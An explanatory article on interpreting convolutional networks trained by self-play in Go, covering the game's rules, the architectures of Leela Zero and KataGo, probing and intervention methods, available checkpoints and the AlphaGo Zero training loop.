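# Interpreting convolutional networks trained by self-play in Go and similar board games

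## Go, self-play and what it means to look inside a network

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. Computer programs have beaten the best professionals since 2016. The strongest of these programs combine a search through possible moves with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Since 2017, training has needed no human games. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to fit what happened in those games. Nobody gives these networks definitions of territory, living groups or ladders. Interpretability researchers try to find out whether the networks form anything corresponding to these concepts anyway, and how they use it.

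### The rules in one position

The small board below, composed for illustration, shows most of what a reader needs to know about Go. X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and the asterisk is an empty point that will matter later.

```
    A B C D E F G H J
 9  . . . . . X O . O
 8  . . X X . . X O .
 7  . X O . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . . . .
 5  . . . . . . . . .
 4  . . . . . . . . .
 3  . . . . . . * . .
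 2  X X X X . . . . .
 1  . X . X . . . . .
```

Players place stones on the intersections and never move them to another point. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The white stone at C7 has two liberties, D7 and C6. The white stone at G9 has only one, H9, so it is in atari, which means Black can capture it by playing H9 and take it off the board.

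After that capture, the new black stone at H9 is in atari, because its only liberty is the point where the captured white stone stood. If White retook at once, the board would look as it did before Black's capture, and the players could repeat the two captures forever. The ko rule forbids this, so White must play elsewhere, preferably a threat that Black must answer, before retaking.

The six black stones in the lower left corner enclose two separate empty points, A1 and C1, called eyes. The group is alive because White cannot capture it even after filling every outside liberty. A white stone at either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye stays empty. A group that cannot get two eyes is usually dead, and players call the question of whether a group will live or die "life and death". The corner group is also unconditionally alive by the strict definition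 in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025), because the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row.

The game ends when both players pass. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the Chinese rules, which give a player one point for every intersection that the player's stones occupy or surround. The surrounded intersections are the player's territory. Black's corner is therefore worth eight points. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives a bonus called the komi, most often 7.5 points. The half point prevents ties. On a full board, Black needs at least 185 of the 361 points to win.

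In the ladder, Black starts by playing C6, which puts the white stone at C7 in atari. White extends to D7 and has two liberties again. Black gives atari at E7, White extends to D6, and Black gives atari again at D5. The chase zigzags down and to the right until it meets the edge, where White's last extension, to J2, gains only one liberty and Black captures twelve stones by playing J1. If there is already a white stone at G3, the point marked with an asterisk, White's chain connects to it on reaching G4 and has three liberties. Black can no longer give atari, and the black stones along both sides of the chain are full of weak points. The stone at G3 is called a ladder breaker. This single stone, four columns away, determines whether Black's opening move at C6 wins twelve stones or wrecks Black's position. The distances are greater on a full-sized board, where reading a long ladder takes about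 60 moves, according to xela in *How LZ reads out ladders*, a thread on a Go players' forum.

Some of the most useful experiments come from two other games, Hex and chess. In Hex, players take turns filling cells, and whoever connects two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain wins (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*). In chess, a player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape.

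### What the network computes and what the search adds

A convolutional network receives the board as grids of numbers, for instance one grid with a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 elsewhere. A convolution computes a new grid from these. For each point of the board, it takes a small window centred there, usually three points by three, multiplies each number in the window by a weight, and puts the sum at that point in the new grid. It uses the same weights at every point.

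Suppose one input grid has a 1 on every empty point, and the weights are 1 for the four direct neighbours and 0 for everything else. On the board above, this convolution outputs 2 at C7 and 1 at G9, the correct liberty counts for those two stones. It also outputs 1 at B2, although the group there has eight liberties, because the window does not cover the rest of the group. To count the liberties of a long chain, a network has to pass information from window to window through many convolutions. Wu (2019) remarks in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that accounting for the whole board would be "hard or impossible" with the limited reach of convolution alone.

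Each grid of numbers that a convolution produces is called a channel, and each number is an activation. A typical layer has 256 channels, which on a 19-by-19 board makes 92,416 activations for a single position. All of these can be read directly, but they are hard to interpret because training sets the weights without labelling what any channel represents.

The network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win, in one pass and without playing out any moves. Monte Carlo tree search explores continuations by growing a tree from the current position. It favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has hardly tried. Each time the search reaches a new position, it runs the network on that position and carries the evaluation back up the tree. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried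 most often.

Search makes a network much stronger, though how much depends on the network. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) found that an early network with a search of 100,000 simulated games per move won 87% of its games against the same network without search. Tian and colleagues found that even with ELF OpenGo's final and far stronger network, doubling the search added about 200 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to win roughly three games in four. Networks can still play well without search. Cazenave (2021), in *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go*, rates the ones he trained at the level of high-ranking amateurs.

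A program can handle a ladder correctly even when the network's initial output is wrong, because the search plays the ladder out to the edge of the board. Interpretability studies therefore mostly switch off the search and examine the network alone.

### From AlphaGo to networks that anyone can download

The early convolutional networks for Go imitated people. Maddison and colleagues trained theirs on 27.4 million positions from human games, and it predicted the human player's move in 55% of the positions held back for testing. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DeepMind's AlphaGo also started by learning from human play, using 30 million positions played by experts, and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2020)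 that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and trained without human games. Tian and colleagues say its training used no outside information except the rules. In December 2017 AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

Dropping the human games had a practical side effect. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) recounts that attempts to copy AlphaGo had stalled partly because few people could get hold of hundreds of thousands of master games. A program that generates its own games removes that obstacle and leaves only the cost of computing. Three projects paid it in different ways:

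- ELF OpenGo came from Facebook, which used 2,000 graphics processors and reached superhuman strength in nine days. An early version won all twenty of its games against four top professionals. Tian and colleagues released the networks, the code and about 20 million self-play games.
- Leela Zero ran on volunteers' machines. As *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes it, a community of contributors donated processor time to repeat DeepMind's approach.
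- KataGo began as the work of David Wu. It overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, which Wu estimates as a fiftieth of the computation, and its code and networks are public too.

DeepMind has not released its own networks. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), which studies how Leela Zero's network handles ladders, gives this as the reason for working on a public replica. By contrast, the main study of AlphaZero's chess network came from DeepMind and Google.

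KataGo is still in training and is moving from convolutional networks to transformers. Volunteers have contributed more than 106 million games to its main run since November 2020. On 25 August 2026, KataGo's maintainers uploaded the first transformers to that run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. A transformer lets every point on the board draw directly on every other point, rather than passing information from neighbour to neighbour. By mid-September, the maintainers reported that training with the new networks was fast and healthy, but that training problems were probably still limiting the networks' strength.

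### Behaviour, readability and use

The claim that a Go network "knows about ladders" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Saying that a Go program knows about ladders may be a claim about its behaviour, that it starts ladders that work and avoids those with a breaker. Lovering and colleagues tested such claims in Hex by building positions in which a player wins only by using a particular pattern correctly. One pattern is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player answers by taking the other. A network that loses the bridge positions cannot use the bridge, but one that wins them might be doing something cruder. The researchers concede that every one of their patterns could be explained as "stop the opponent's chain, which is about to win".

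Or the claim may be that a researcher can read the concept from the activations. The usual method is to label many positions, run the network on them, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, did this for Go and contrasted it with earlier work, which had looked only at the moves. They call the method fundamentally correlational, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, say the same of their own probes. The liberty-counting convolution described above shows why. Its channel would contain the liberties of every single stone, and a probe would read them without error even if every later layer multiplied that channel by zero.

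The strongest reading is that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. To support it, someone has to interfere. In her study of Leela Zero, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du ran the network on a board without a ladder breaker, replaced some of its activations with those from the same board with a breaker, and measured how far the probability of the ladder move fell. If it falls, those activations make a difference to the choice. Lovering and colleagues, who warn that information "may be encoded but not used", ran no experiment of this kind, so their results in Hex cover behaviour and readability and stop there. (Their network was also not convolutional.)

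A network may also use something that resembles a human concept without matching it. In a comment under Du's article, an expert Go player doubts that these networks count liberties literally, and expects them to track something closer to the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. In most positions the two numbers would rise and fall together, so a probe for literal liberties would score well even if the player is right. The positions where the probe fails would be the interesting ones.

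### Why board games suit the question

Researchers had found human-like concepts in neural networks before, but mostly in networks that learned from human material. An image classifier trains on photographs that people have sorted into categories, so the categories may simply have come in with the data. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because this explanation is not available for it. Its training games consist of moves and results, with no commentary and no names for anything. The argument is stronger for some concepts than for others. Liberties are part of the rule of capture, and it would be odd if a strong network had nothing like them. Eyes and ladders appear nowhere in the rules. They are consequences that players worked out over centuries, and a self-play network that represents them must have got there through play as well. (KataGo is a partial exception, since its inputs include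 some hand-made Go features.)

Du argues that Go is better suited than chess to studying what a network has learned. A chess position with a pawn on d4 is quite different from one with a pawn on e4, so a chess network may do well by memorising. In Go, the same shape can appear almost anywhere on a much larger board. This favours a general method over a list of cases, and researchers can hope to find such a method in the network.

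The other attraction is that a computer can supply the labels. A few lines of code determine whether a group is in atari. Life and death takes more work, but a program can often prove the answer. The two solvers that Shih and colleagues studied settled 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun, and the better solver took no more than five minutes on each. The study examined seven problems closely, and in two of them the solvers' answer differed from the book's. In one, Cho's book rejects the solvers' move because it leaves Black with less territory, though the group does live. In the other, the book gives a single correct first move, and the solver proved that a second one works. So a computed label can be better than an expert's, provided the definition is right. "Lives" and "lives with as much territory as possible" are different concepts, and a probe for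 one would look slightly wrong to someone who had the other in mind.

Some concepts that players talk about have no such definition. Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules for detecting walls, cuts, eyes and ladders, but did not attempt any for influence or for *sente*, roughly the initiative. The only labels for ideas like these come from what people have written about their games, so testing a network for them relies on human judgment even if its training did not.

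## Choosing a network and knowing its parts

Leela Zero and KataGo are the obvious networks to study, since both play above human level and anyone can download their weights. For interpretability, the main difference between them is their input. Leela Zero's network receives the stones and whose turn it is. KataGo's also receives several features that a researcher might want to look for inside the network, such as which stones a ladder would capture. Leela Zero also has the simpler design, and KataGo's is easiest to understand as a set of changes to it.

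### What Leela Zero receives

Leela Zero's README file, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists 18 input planes, each a 19-by-19 grid of zeros and ones. Planes 1 to 8 mark the stones of the player to move, first in the current position and then in each of the previous seven. Planes 9 to 16 do the same for the opponent's stones. Plane 17 is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros otherwise, and plane 18 is the opposite. Together the planes hold 6,498 numbers per position, none of which states which stones form a group or what liberties a group has.

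The network needs the earlier positions because of ko. On the small board above, once Black has captured the stone at G9, the current position alone doesn't show that White is forbidden to retake immediately. A researcher who composes a test position therefore has to invent a history for it. Self-play never produces a hundred stones preceded by seven empty boards, so if the network gives an odd output for such an input, the missing history may be the cause.

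The planes also separate the mover's stones from the opponent's, rather than black from white, and labels work best if they do the same. "Black's group is in atari" refers to different planes depending on whose turn it is, whereas "the opponent's group is in atari" always refers to the same ones. Planes 17 and 18 supply the colour, which still matters for the score because White receives the komi.

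### The residual block

The first convolution turns the 18 planes into 256 channels. Every later stage up to the output heads keeps that format, 256 grids of 19 by 19, and the largest Leela Zero network passes them through 40 residual blocks. If x stands for the 256 channels that enter a block and y for the 256 that leave it, then

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x + F(x)\big), \qquad F(x) = N_2\Big(W_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}\big(N_1(W_1 * x)\big)\Big)$$

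W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two 3-by-3 convolutions, and the asterisk means "convolve". ReLU, the rectifier, replaces every negative number with zero. N₁ and N₂ are batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each channel within a steady range during training. In a finished network, it scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) give the same order of steps for AlphaGo Zero, with the last rectifier after the addition.

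The addition makes it easy for a block to leave a channel unchanged, since F(x) only has to be zero there. A channel can therefore keep the same meaning through many blocks, although this isn't guaranteed.

The rectifier after the addition complicates this. Suppose a channel has the value 3 at some point on the board. If the block adds −1, the next block receives 2. If it adds −5, the next block receives 0, just as if the channel had started at 4. So a block can erase what earlier blocks added, and the final activations are not a plain sum of forty contributions.

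### The two heads

After the last block, the network splits into two heads. The policy head starts with a 1-by-1 convolution, which reduces the 256 numbers at each point to two without using values from neighbouring points. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, then turns the resulting 722 numbers into 362 scores, one for each point on the board and one for passing. A final step converts the scores into probabilities.

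The value head reduces the 256 channels to one. One fully connected layer turns that channel's 361 numbers into 256, and another turns those into a single number between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the player to move will probably win.

### Counting the weights

Each convolution inside a block has nine weights for every pair of an incoming and an outgoing channel. Forty blocks with two convolutions each therefore have

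40 × 2 × 256 × 256 × 9 = 47,185,920 weights.

Published parameter counts closely match the sum above. Cazenave reports 23,642,469 parameters for a residual network with 20 blocks of 256 channels and 47,266,149 for one with 40 blocks. Each of the 20 extra blocks therefore adds 1,181,184 parameters. The sum gives 1,179,648, and the other 1,536 are presumably normalisation constants and biases.

In Leela Zero, the first convolution has only about 41,000 weights, the policy head 262,000 and the value head 93,000. The heads together make up less than 1% of the network, so a person can plot their weights and work out what they do, which nobody can do with the blocks.

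The weights are easy to access. The README on Ecosyste.ms describes the weights file as plain text, with the blocks first, then the policy head, then the value head. In this format, a 40-block network takes up 339 lines, most of them very long.

A smaller network may be enough for many questions. Cazenave's 20-block network chose the same move as KataGo in 55.12% of test positions, compared with 55.21% for the 40-block network, and ran more than 50% faster. Both learned from a fixed collection of KataGo's games, so the result does not show that extra depth is useless in self-play.

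The smallest network in KataGo's first run had 6 blocks of 96 channels, or about a million weights by the same calculation. Wu rates it at the level of a strong or top amateur when it is used with a search of up to 1,600 positions per move. The next size up, with 10 blocks of 128 channels and about three million weights, reached the level of a strong professional. A researcher who wants to understand every part of a circuit, rather than study the strongest player available, has good reason to start with networks this small.

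### How far information travels

A 3-by-3 window reaches one point in every direction, including diagonally. In Leela Zero, information therefore travels one point in the first convolution and two more in each block, or 2n + 1 points after n blocks. Opposite edges of the board are 18 steps apart. Eight blocks cover only 17 steps, so crossing the board takes nine blocks.

In the ladder from the previous section, the breaker at G3 is four columns and three rows away from Black's first move at C6. Information travels at most three points by the end of the first block and one point further in the first convolution of the second, so no activation at C6 can depend on the breaker before that convolution. Any earlier dependence in an experiment's results means there is a bug in the code.

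A ladder advances one point diagonally every four moves, so a 60-move ladder covers about 15 points. A search has to play out those moves one by one, but in the network, seven blocks are enough for a stone at the far end to influence the point where the ladder starts.

A network does not necessarily use all the information within its reach, and some calculations may have to follow a longer path across the board. Suppose a network counts the liberties of a winding chain by passing a running total from stone to stone. Each step takes about one convolution, so a chain that doubles back on itself needs far more blocks than the distance between its ends suggests. Forty blocks allow 81 steps in all.

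The limit also applies only to the layers before the heads. The fully connected layers in the heads draw on the whole board, so even a network with a single block could sum a feature over all 361 points. But these layers give each point fixed weights, so they cannot trace a chain along whatever path it takes.

### The edge of the board

At the edge of the board, part of the 3-by-3 window extends past the board. The network fills the missing places with zeros, which is called zero padding. In the stone planes, a zero also means an empty point, so the area outside the board looks like more empty board.

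An input plane full of ones lets a convolution detect the edge of the board. A convolution that adds up the nine numbers in its window outputs 9 in the middle of the board, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. AlphaGo Zero had one plane that could serve this purpose, but it was all ones only when Black was to move. On White's turns it was all zeros, so the same convolution output 0 everywhere.

The original design therefore gave the network more information about the edge when it played Black. The README on Ecosyste.ms calls this a slight imbalance and gives it as the reason for Leela Zero's eighteenth plane. With two colour planes, one is always full of ones. The handicap for White cannot have been severe, because the first convolution can add a constant to a channel, and the zeros around that channel reveal the edge to the next convolution.

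Convolutions use the same weights everywhere, so a shape produces the same activations wherever it appears, as long as everything within reach is the same too. Padding limits this property. From the fifth block on, even the centre point has some padding within reach, and a network can start to treat the same shape differently in different parts of the board. The architecture doesn't ensure that a network treats rotated or reflected shapes alike. The network has to learn from its training games that a ladder running down to the left works like one running down to the right, and it may learn the two separately.

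### What KataGo adds

KataGo's network, as Wu describes it, also has 18 input planes, but the match in number is a coincidence. An ordinary program computes nine of them before the network runs:

- Three planes mark stones whose groups have exactly one, two or three liberties.
- Three planes mark stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the two before it.
- One plane marks moves that catch an opponent's stones in a ladder.
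- Two planes, one for each player, mark areas that are unconditionally alive.

The other nine planes contain the stones, the last five moves, any point that ko forbids and the extent of the board. Ten more numbers describe things that have no location, such as the komi and the ruleset.

The blocks differ as well. KataGo normalises and rectifies before each convolution and leaves the sum alone:

$$y = x + W_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(N_2\big(W_1 * \mathrm{ReLU}(N_1(x))\big)\Big)$$

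Activations between blocks can now be negative, and the output of the last block is the sum of the first convolution's output and everything the blocks have added. This makes it easier to attribute a result to a particular block. But each block's contribution depends on the blocks before it, so removing one block changes what later blocks add.

Two or three of the blocks also contain global pooling, which summarises a whole channel in a few numbers. In the 20-block network, such a block takes 64 channels and computes three numbers from each: the mean, the mean scaled by board size, and the maximum. A fully connected layer turns these 192 numbers into one adjustment for each of the other 192 channels, which the block adds at every point.

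Pooling is useful in ko, for example, because whether to start a ko fight depends on the threats each side has elsewhere, perhaps in the opposite corner. If a channel marked ko threats, its maximum would show whether there were any on the board and its mean would indicate how many, but neither would show where they were. Wu also suggests that pooling lets local moves depend on the overall score, just as strong players choose simpler moves when they are ahead.

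Pooling makes activations harder to interpret. KataGo's first convolution uses a 5-by-5 window, so without pooling, information would travel two points there and two more in each block. In the six-block network, that adds up to 14 points, too few to cross a full board. With pooling, any activation from the first pooling block on may depend on any stone. The researcher can no longer assume from distance alone that an early activation at C6 doesn't reflect a breaker at G3, and has to test whether it does.

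KataGo's heads predict the final owner of each point and the final score, which Leela Zero's do not. KataGo's policy head computes its output for passing from pooled values, whereas Leela Zero has no separate place for information about the whole board and stores some of it at the board's edges. KataGo's heads also work on any board from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, while Leela Zero's fully connected layers fix the size at 19 by 19.

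### When a finding is not a discovery

Some findings are uninformative because the hand-made inputs already contain the answer. On the small board, KataGo's input marks the white stone at G9 as having one liberty and the one at C7 as having two. Another plane marks C7 as capturable in a ladder, unless White has a stone at G3. A probe for atari or for working ladders could therefore score perfectly on the input planes alone. A high score in the first few blocks shows only that this information is still present there.

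The ownership output has a similar effect at the other end of the network. Training directly rewards KataGo for predicting who will hold each point, so its last layers should be expected to contain something like territory. Leela Zero has no such training target, so finding territory in its last layers is better evidence that the concept arose by itself.

KataGo could still be trained without these aids, but more slowly. Wu ran shorter training runs of about two days, each without one component. Reaching the same strength took about 1.55 times as long without the hand-made inputs and two small shortcuts for ending games, 1.60 times as long without global pooling, and 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score outputs. So a network can play well without ladder information in its inputs. Two KataGo networks that differed only in these inputs would make a good comparison for a probing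 study, since any ladder concept in the network without them would have to come from play.

KataGo's inputs leave many questions about the network open. The liberty planes stop at three, so the network has to work out larger counts itself. These counts matter in capturing races, where two groups without eyes each try to fill the other's liberties first. No plane marks eyes, and the planes for safe areas cover only groups that survive without any reply. Most living groups in a real game survive only because their owner would answer correctly. A study of life and death that leaves out the unconditionally safe groups can therefore still reveal something that the inputs don't supply.

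The inputs also allow an experiment that Leela Zero's do not. A researcher can erase the ladder planes, leave every stone in place, and measure how far the probability of the ladder move falls. If the probability barely changes, the network has some other way of judging ladders. However, the network never sees a ladder on the board with the ladder planes erased during training, so it might respond to the mismatch itself.

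### Nested blocks and transformers

In 2023, KataGo replaced its plain residual blocks with a design that Wu calls a "nested bottleneck resnet". He announced the change in the Go forum thread *KataGo*, under the user name lightvector (2023). A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels with a 1-by-1 convolution, does its main computation on the reduced channels, and then restores the original number of channels before adding the result to the input. In a nested bottleneck, the main computation takes place in smaller residual blocks, each of which adds its own input to its output.

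The name b18c384nbt stands for 18 of these blocks with 384 channels. According to KataGo's release notes, *New Neural Net Architecture!*, a network of this type was about as strong as the older ones with 60 plain blocks and ran faster on many machines. The number of blocks is therefore a poor way to compare old and new networks. Halfway through 18 nested blocks is not the same stage as halfway through 18 plain ones, and information no longer travels two points per block. Activations inside the bottleneck also use different channels from those outside it, so a researcher has to choose which to probe.

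Larger versions followed. KataGo's training site lists the first 28-block network in May 2024. It was expected to beat the 18-block networks even at equal thinking time, despite being slower. Outside contributors provided a b28c512nbt network in March 2026 and a b40c768nbt network in April 2026. One of them trained the b28c512nbt network mostly on KataGo's public games, using a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

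KataGo describes version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, as its first official release to support transformers. It calls the new models "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". In November 2026 the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768. If the name follows the older scheme, it has 11 blocks and 768 channels.

The ratings favour slower networks because they come from games in which both sides examine the same number of positions. By KataGo's estimate, each doubling in speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points. The ratings also measure the network together with its search.

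*Transformer Progress* (2024), from the chess project Leela Chess Zero, reports that the transformer BT4 plays 270 Elo points better than the project's strongest convolutional network when both choose moves from their own move probabilities, without search. This corresponds to scoring about 83% in a match. BT4 also has fewer parameters and needs less computation.

For a study of ladders or long chains, a transformer removes the limit on distance and, unlike pooling, can preserve where the information came from. It also gives researchers attention weights to examine, which determine how much each point draws on every other. Methods that trace a signal as it spreads from neighbour to neighbour are much less useful on a transformer.

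Transformers are also useful as a control. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes one that researchers trained to test whether convolution causes a weakness that many Go programs share. They estimate that it falls just short of superhuman strength when it searches 32,768 positions per move. Other researchers have built hybrids of residual and transformer blocks.

### Checkpoints and their histories

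A study of when a concept appears needs many checkpoints from one run, and all the public runs have some flaw. Leela Zero's networks are numbered, and Wu used about every fifth one from LZ30 to LZ225 as opponents for KataGo. But bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's run, which may have delayed when concepts appeared. Leela Zero also trained at various points on games by ELF OpenGo's networks, so the two are not independent, and a concept found in both may have passed from one to the other.

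Both Leela Zero and KataGo started with small networks and moved to larger ones. KataGo's 19-day run used four sizes. Each larger network trained on the same games as the current one and replaced it after catching up. Channel 50 in one size does not correspond to channel 50 in the next, so a probe must be retrained for each size, and a sudden jump in its score may be due to the switch.

KataGo's current run started from the end of an earlier run, so it shows how an already strong player improved, not how a network first learns from random moves. By KataGo's count, 958 networks have been uploaded. The available networks include the 2026 ones from outside contributors, which do not belong in a timeline with the rest.

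Leela Zero's README also links to a weaker network trained on human games, which is a useful control. If a concept appears in that network but not in the self-play networks, it probably came from human play.

Small boards make it easier to check labels by exhaustive calculation, and two projects offer networks for them. SAI, a relative of Leela Zero, has strong 9-by-9 networks, handles any komi and can optionally use ladder planes. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* is much stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks. Its training games started from positions in various datasets, so it was not trained purely on its own openings.

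| Network | Inputs | Size | Checkpoints | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Stones in eight positions; side to move | Up to 40 blocks of 256 channels; 47 million weights | Numbered series, with changes of size | How a network gets liberties, ladders or territory from stones alone |
| ELF OpenGo | Compatible with Leela Zero's | 20 blocks of 256 channels; 24 million weights | Public | Whether a finding in Leela Zero holds in a related network |
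| KataGo, first 19-day run | Nine of 18 planes made by hand | From 6 blocks of 96 channels to 20 of 256; 1 to 24 million weights | Public models from a run with four sizes | Eyes, capturing races and how a network uses a ladder plane |
| KataGo, nested bottleneck | KataGo's format; check the features for each version | b18c384nbt, b28c512nbt, b40c768nbt | Many from the current run; some from outside contributors | What very strong convolutional networks represent |
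| KataGo, transformer | KataGo's format; check the features for each version | For example b11c768 | Since July 2026 | Whether a finding depends on convolution |
| SAI and KataGo, 9-by-9 | SAI: any komi, optional ladder planes; KataGo: its own format | 81 points per channel | Separate releases | Life and death with labels that a solver can prove |

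## What self-play trains the network to predict

The networks in the table above start with random weights. Self-play training adjusts these weights to better predict how a search will distribute its visits among the possible moves and who will win the game. KataGo is also trained to make a few other predictions. Anything else that a network such as Leela Zero comes to represent either helped with these two predictions or is a by-product of the training.

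### The AlphaGo Zero loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop of four steps, which run in parallel on different machines:

1. The program plays games against itself, 25,000 per round. Before each move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one path down the tree and evaluates the position at the end. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most-visited move.
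2. For every position *s*, it stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the result of the game, *z*. The result is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, in batches of 2,048. It adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to π and its evaluation closer to *z*.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

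Self-play training works because the search plays better than the network that guides it. Training moves the network towards the search's choices, and the next searches start from better probabilities and evaluations. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and, after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

Leela Zero's README on Ecosyste.ms describes the program as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of this system. KataGo follows the same loop but has a less strict step 4, in which a new network needs to win only 100 of 200 games. Neighbouring checkpoints may therefore be equally strong.

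AlphaGo Zero also trains on rotated and reflected copies of its positions, so a ladder from one game provides examples in all eight orientations.

### How the search distributes its visits

At each position in the tree, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

This rule is called PUCT. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *N* is its number of visits. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores, and Wu uses 1.1 for KataGo. The second term shrinks with each visit to the move, so a move that keeps getting visits must have a good average.

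Suppose the search visits only three moves, A, B and C. The table shows each move's visit count after 1,600 simulations, the training target these counts produce, and two quantities used below.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Target | Second term of PUCT | Part of the policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.018 | 0.520 |
| B | 0.3 | 300 | 0.1875 | 0.044 | 0.226 |
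| C | 0.2 | 100 | 0.0625 | 0.087 | 0.101 |

Because the search always chooses the move with the highest total, the three totals end up roughly equal. C's second term is 0.07 higher than A's, so its average evaluation must be about 0.07 lower. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is 3.4 percentage points of winning probability. A received twelve times as many visits as C despite being only slightly better, so a low policy probability is weak evidence that a move is bad.

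If all three moves had the same evaluation, the visits would roughly follow the network's own probabilities, at 800, 480 and 320. The target would then repeat the network's existing preference and exaggerate it a little. According to KataGo's documentation, the +1 in the formula and the rounding to whole visits usually make the visit shares sharper than the probabilities, even when the search has found no difference between the moves. Over many rounds, this can turn a slight preference into a strong one. KataGo counters the effect by flattening the probabilities a little at the start of each search. A network's strong preference for one of two equivalent moves may have no basis in the position.

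### The loss

Training minimises a single number, the loss. If *p* is the network's move probabilities, *v* its evaluation and θ its weights, then

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln p(a) \;+\; \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the evaluation. The second, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often. The third is a small penalty on the squares of all the weights, with λ = 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

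In the example, the policy part of the loss is

−(0.75 ln 0.5 + 0.1875 ln 0.3 + 0.0625 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.85.

If the player to move went on to win and the network's evaluation was 0.4, the value part is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The total is about 1.21 before the weight penalty.

Neither part of the loss can normally reach zero. Even if the network matched the target exactly, the policy part would still be 0.70, so only about 0.14 of the 0.85 is avoidable. Training reduces this avoidable part by raising A's score and lowering those of B and C. For the value part, an evaluation of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. If that is exactly right, the squared error is 0.36 in the 70% of games that the player wins and 1.96 in the rest. The average is 0.84, and no other forecast would do better. The result of one game is weak evidence of whether an evaluation was right, and all the positions from that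 game share the same result.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, scores a draw in chess as 0, so an evaluation near zero can mean either a likely draw or a sharp position that either side may win. In Go, a komi of 7.5 points rules out draws, so an evaluation near zero can only mean that either side may win.

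### What the outputs stand for

The policy learns to approximate the result of a search. Silver and colleagues write that training "projects" the search's choices back into the network. In their tests, AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network was rated 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without searching and 5,185 with search, so the policy alone lacks much of the strength of the full program. Still, 3,055 is close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion.

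Compression gives the network a reason to form concepts. If a search finds that a ladder fails 40 moves later, the starting move receives few visits. The network can match that target only by recognising the failure in a single pass, for example by detecting the ladder breaker. (Even so, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late.)

The policy is also not a model of how people play. On professional games, AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network gave its highest probability to the professional's move in 49.0% of positions, compared with 54.3% for the same architecture trained on human games. Yet the self-play network predicted the winners of those games more accurately, with a squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, so its evaluations evidently apply beyond its own games.

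The value output predicts the result of a game between the programs that generated the recent self-play games, so it depends on how strong those programs are. Suppose a black group can live, but only through a sequence that these programs usually miss. A solver would label the group alive, but the network would have a lower loss if it treated the group as dead, because the group usually dies in those games. When the value output disagrees with a solver, the network may have misread the position, or it may have correctly predicted that the programs would misplay it.

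In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) compared such forecasts in Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex with the results of perfect play, which a solver can compute for these games. They trained AlphaZero networks with searches of between 32 and 512 simulations per move. The more search the training games used, the closer the networks' values came to those of perfect play, as one would expect if the value tracks the strength of the players.

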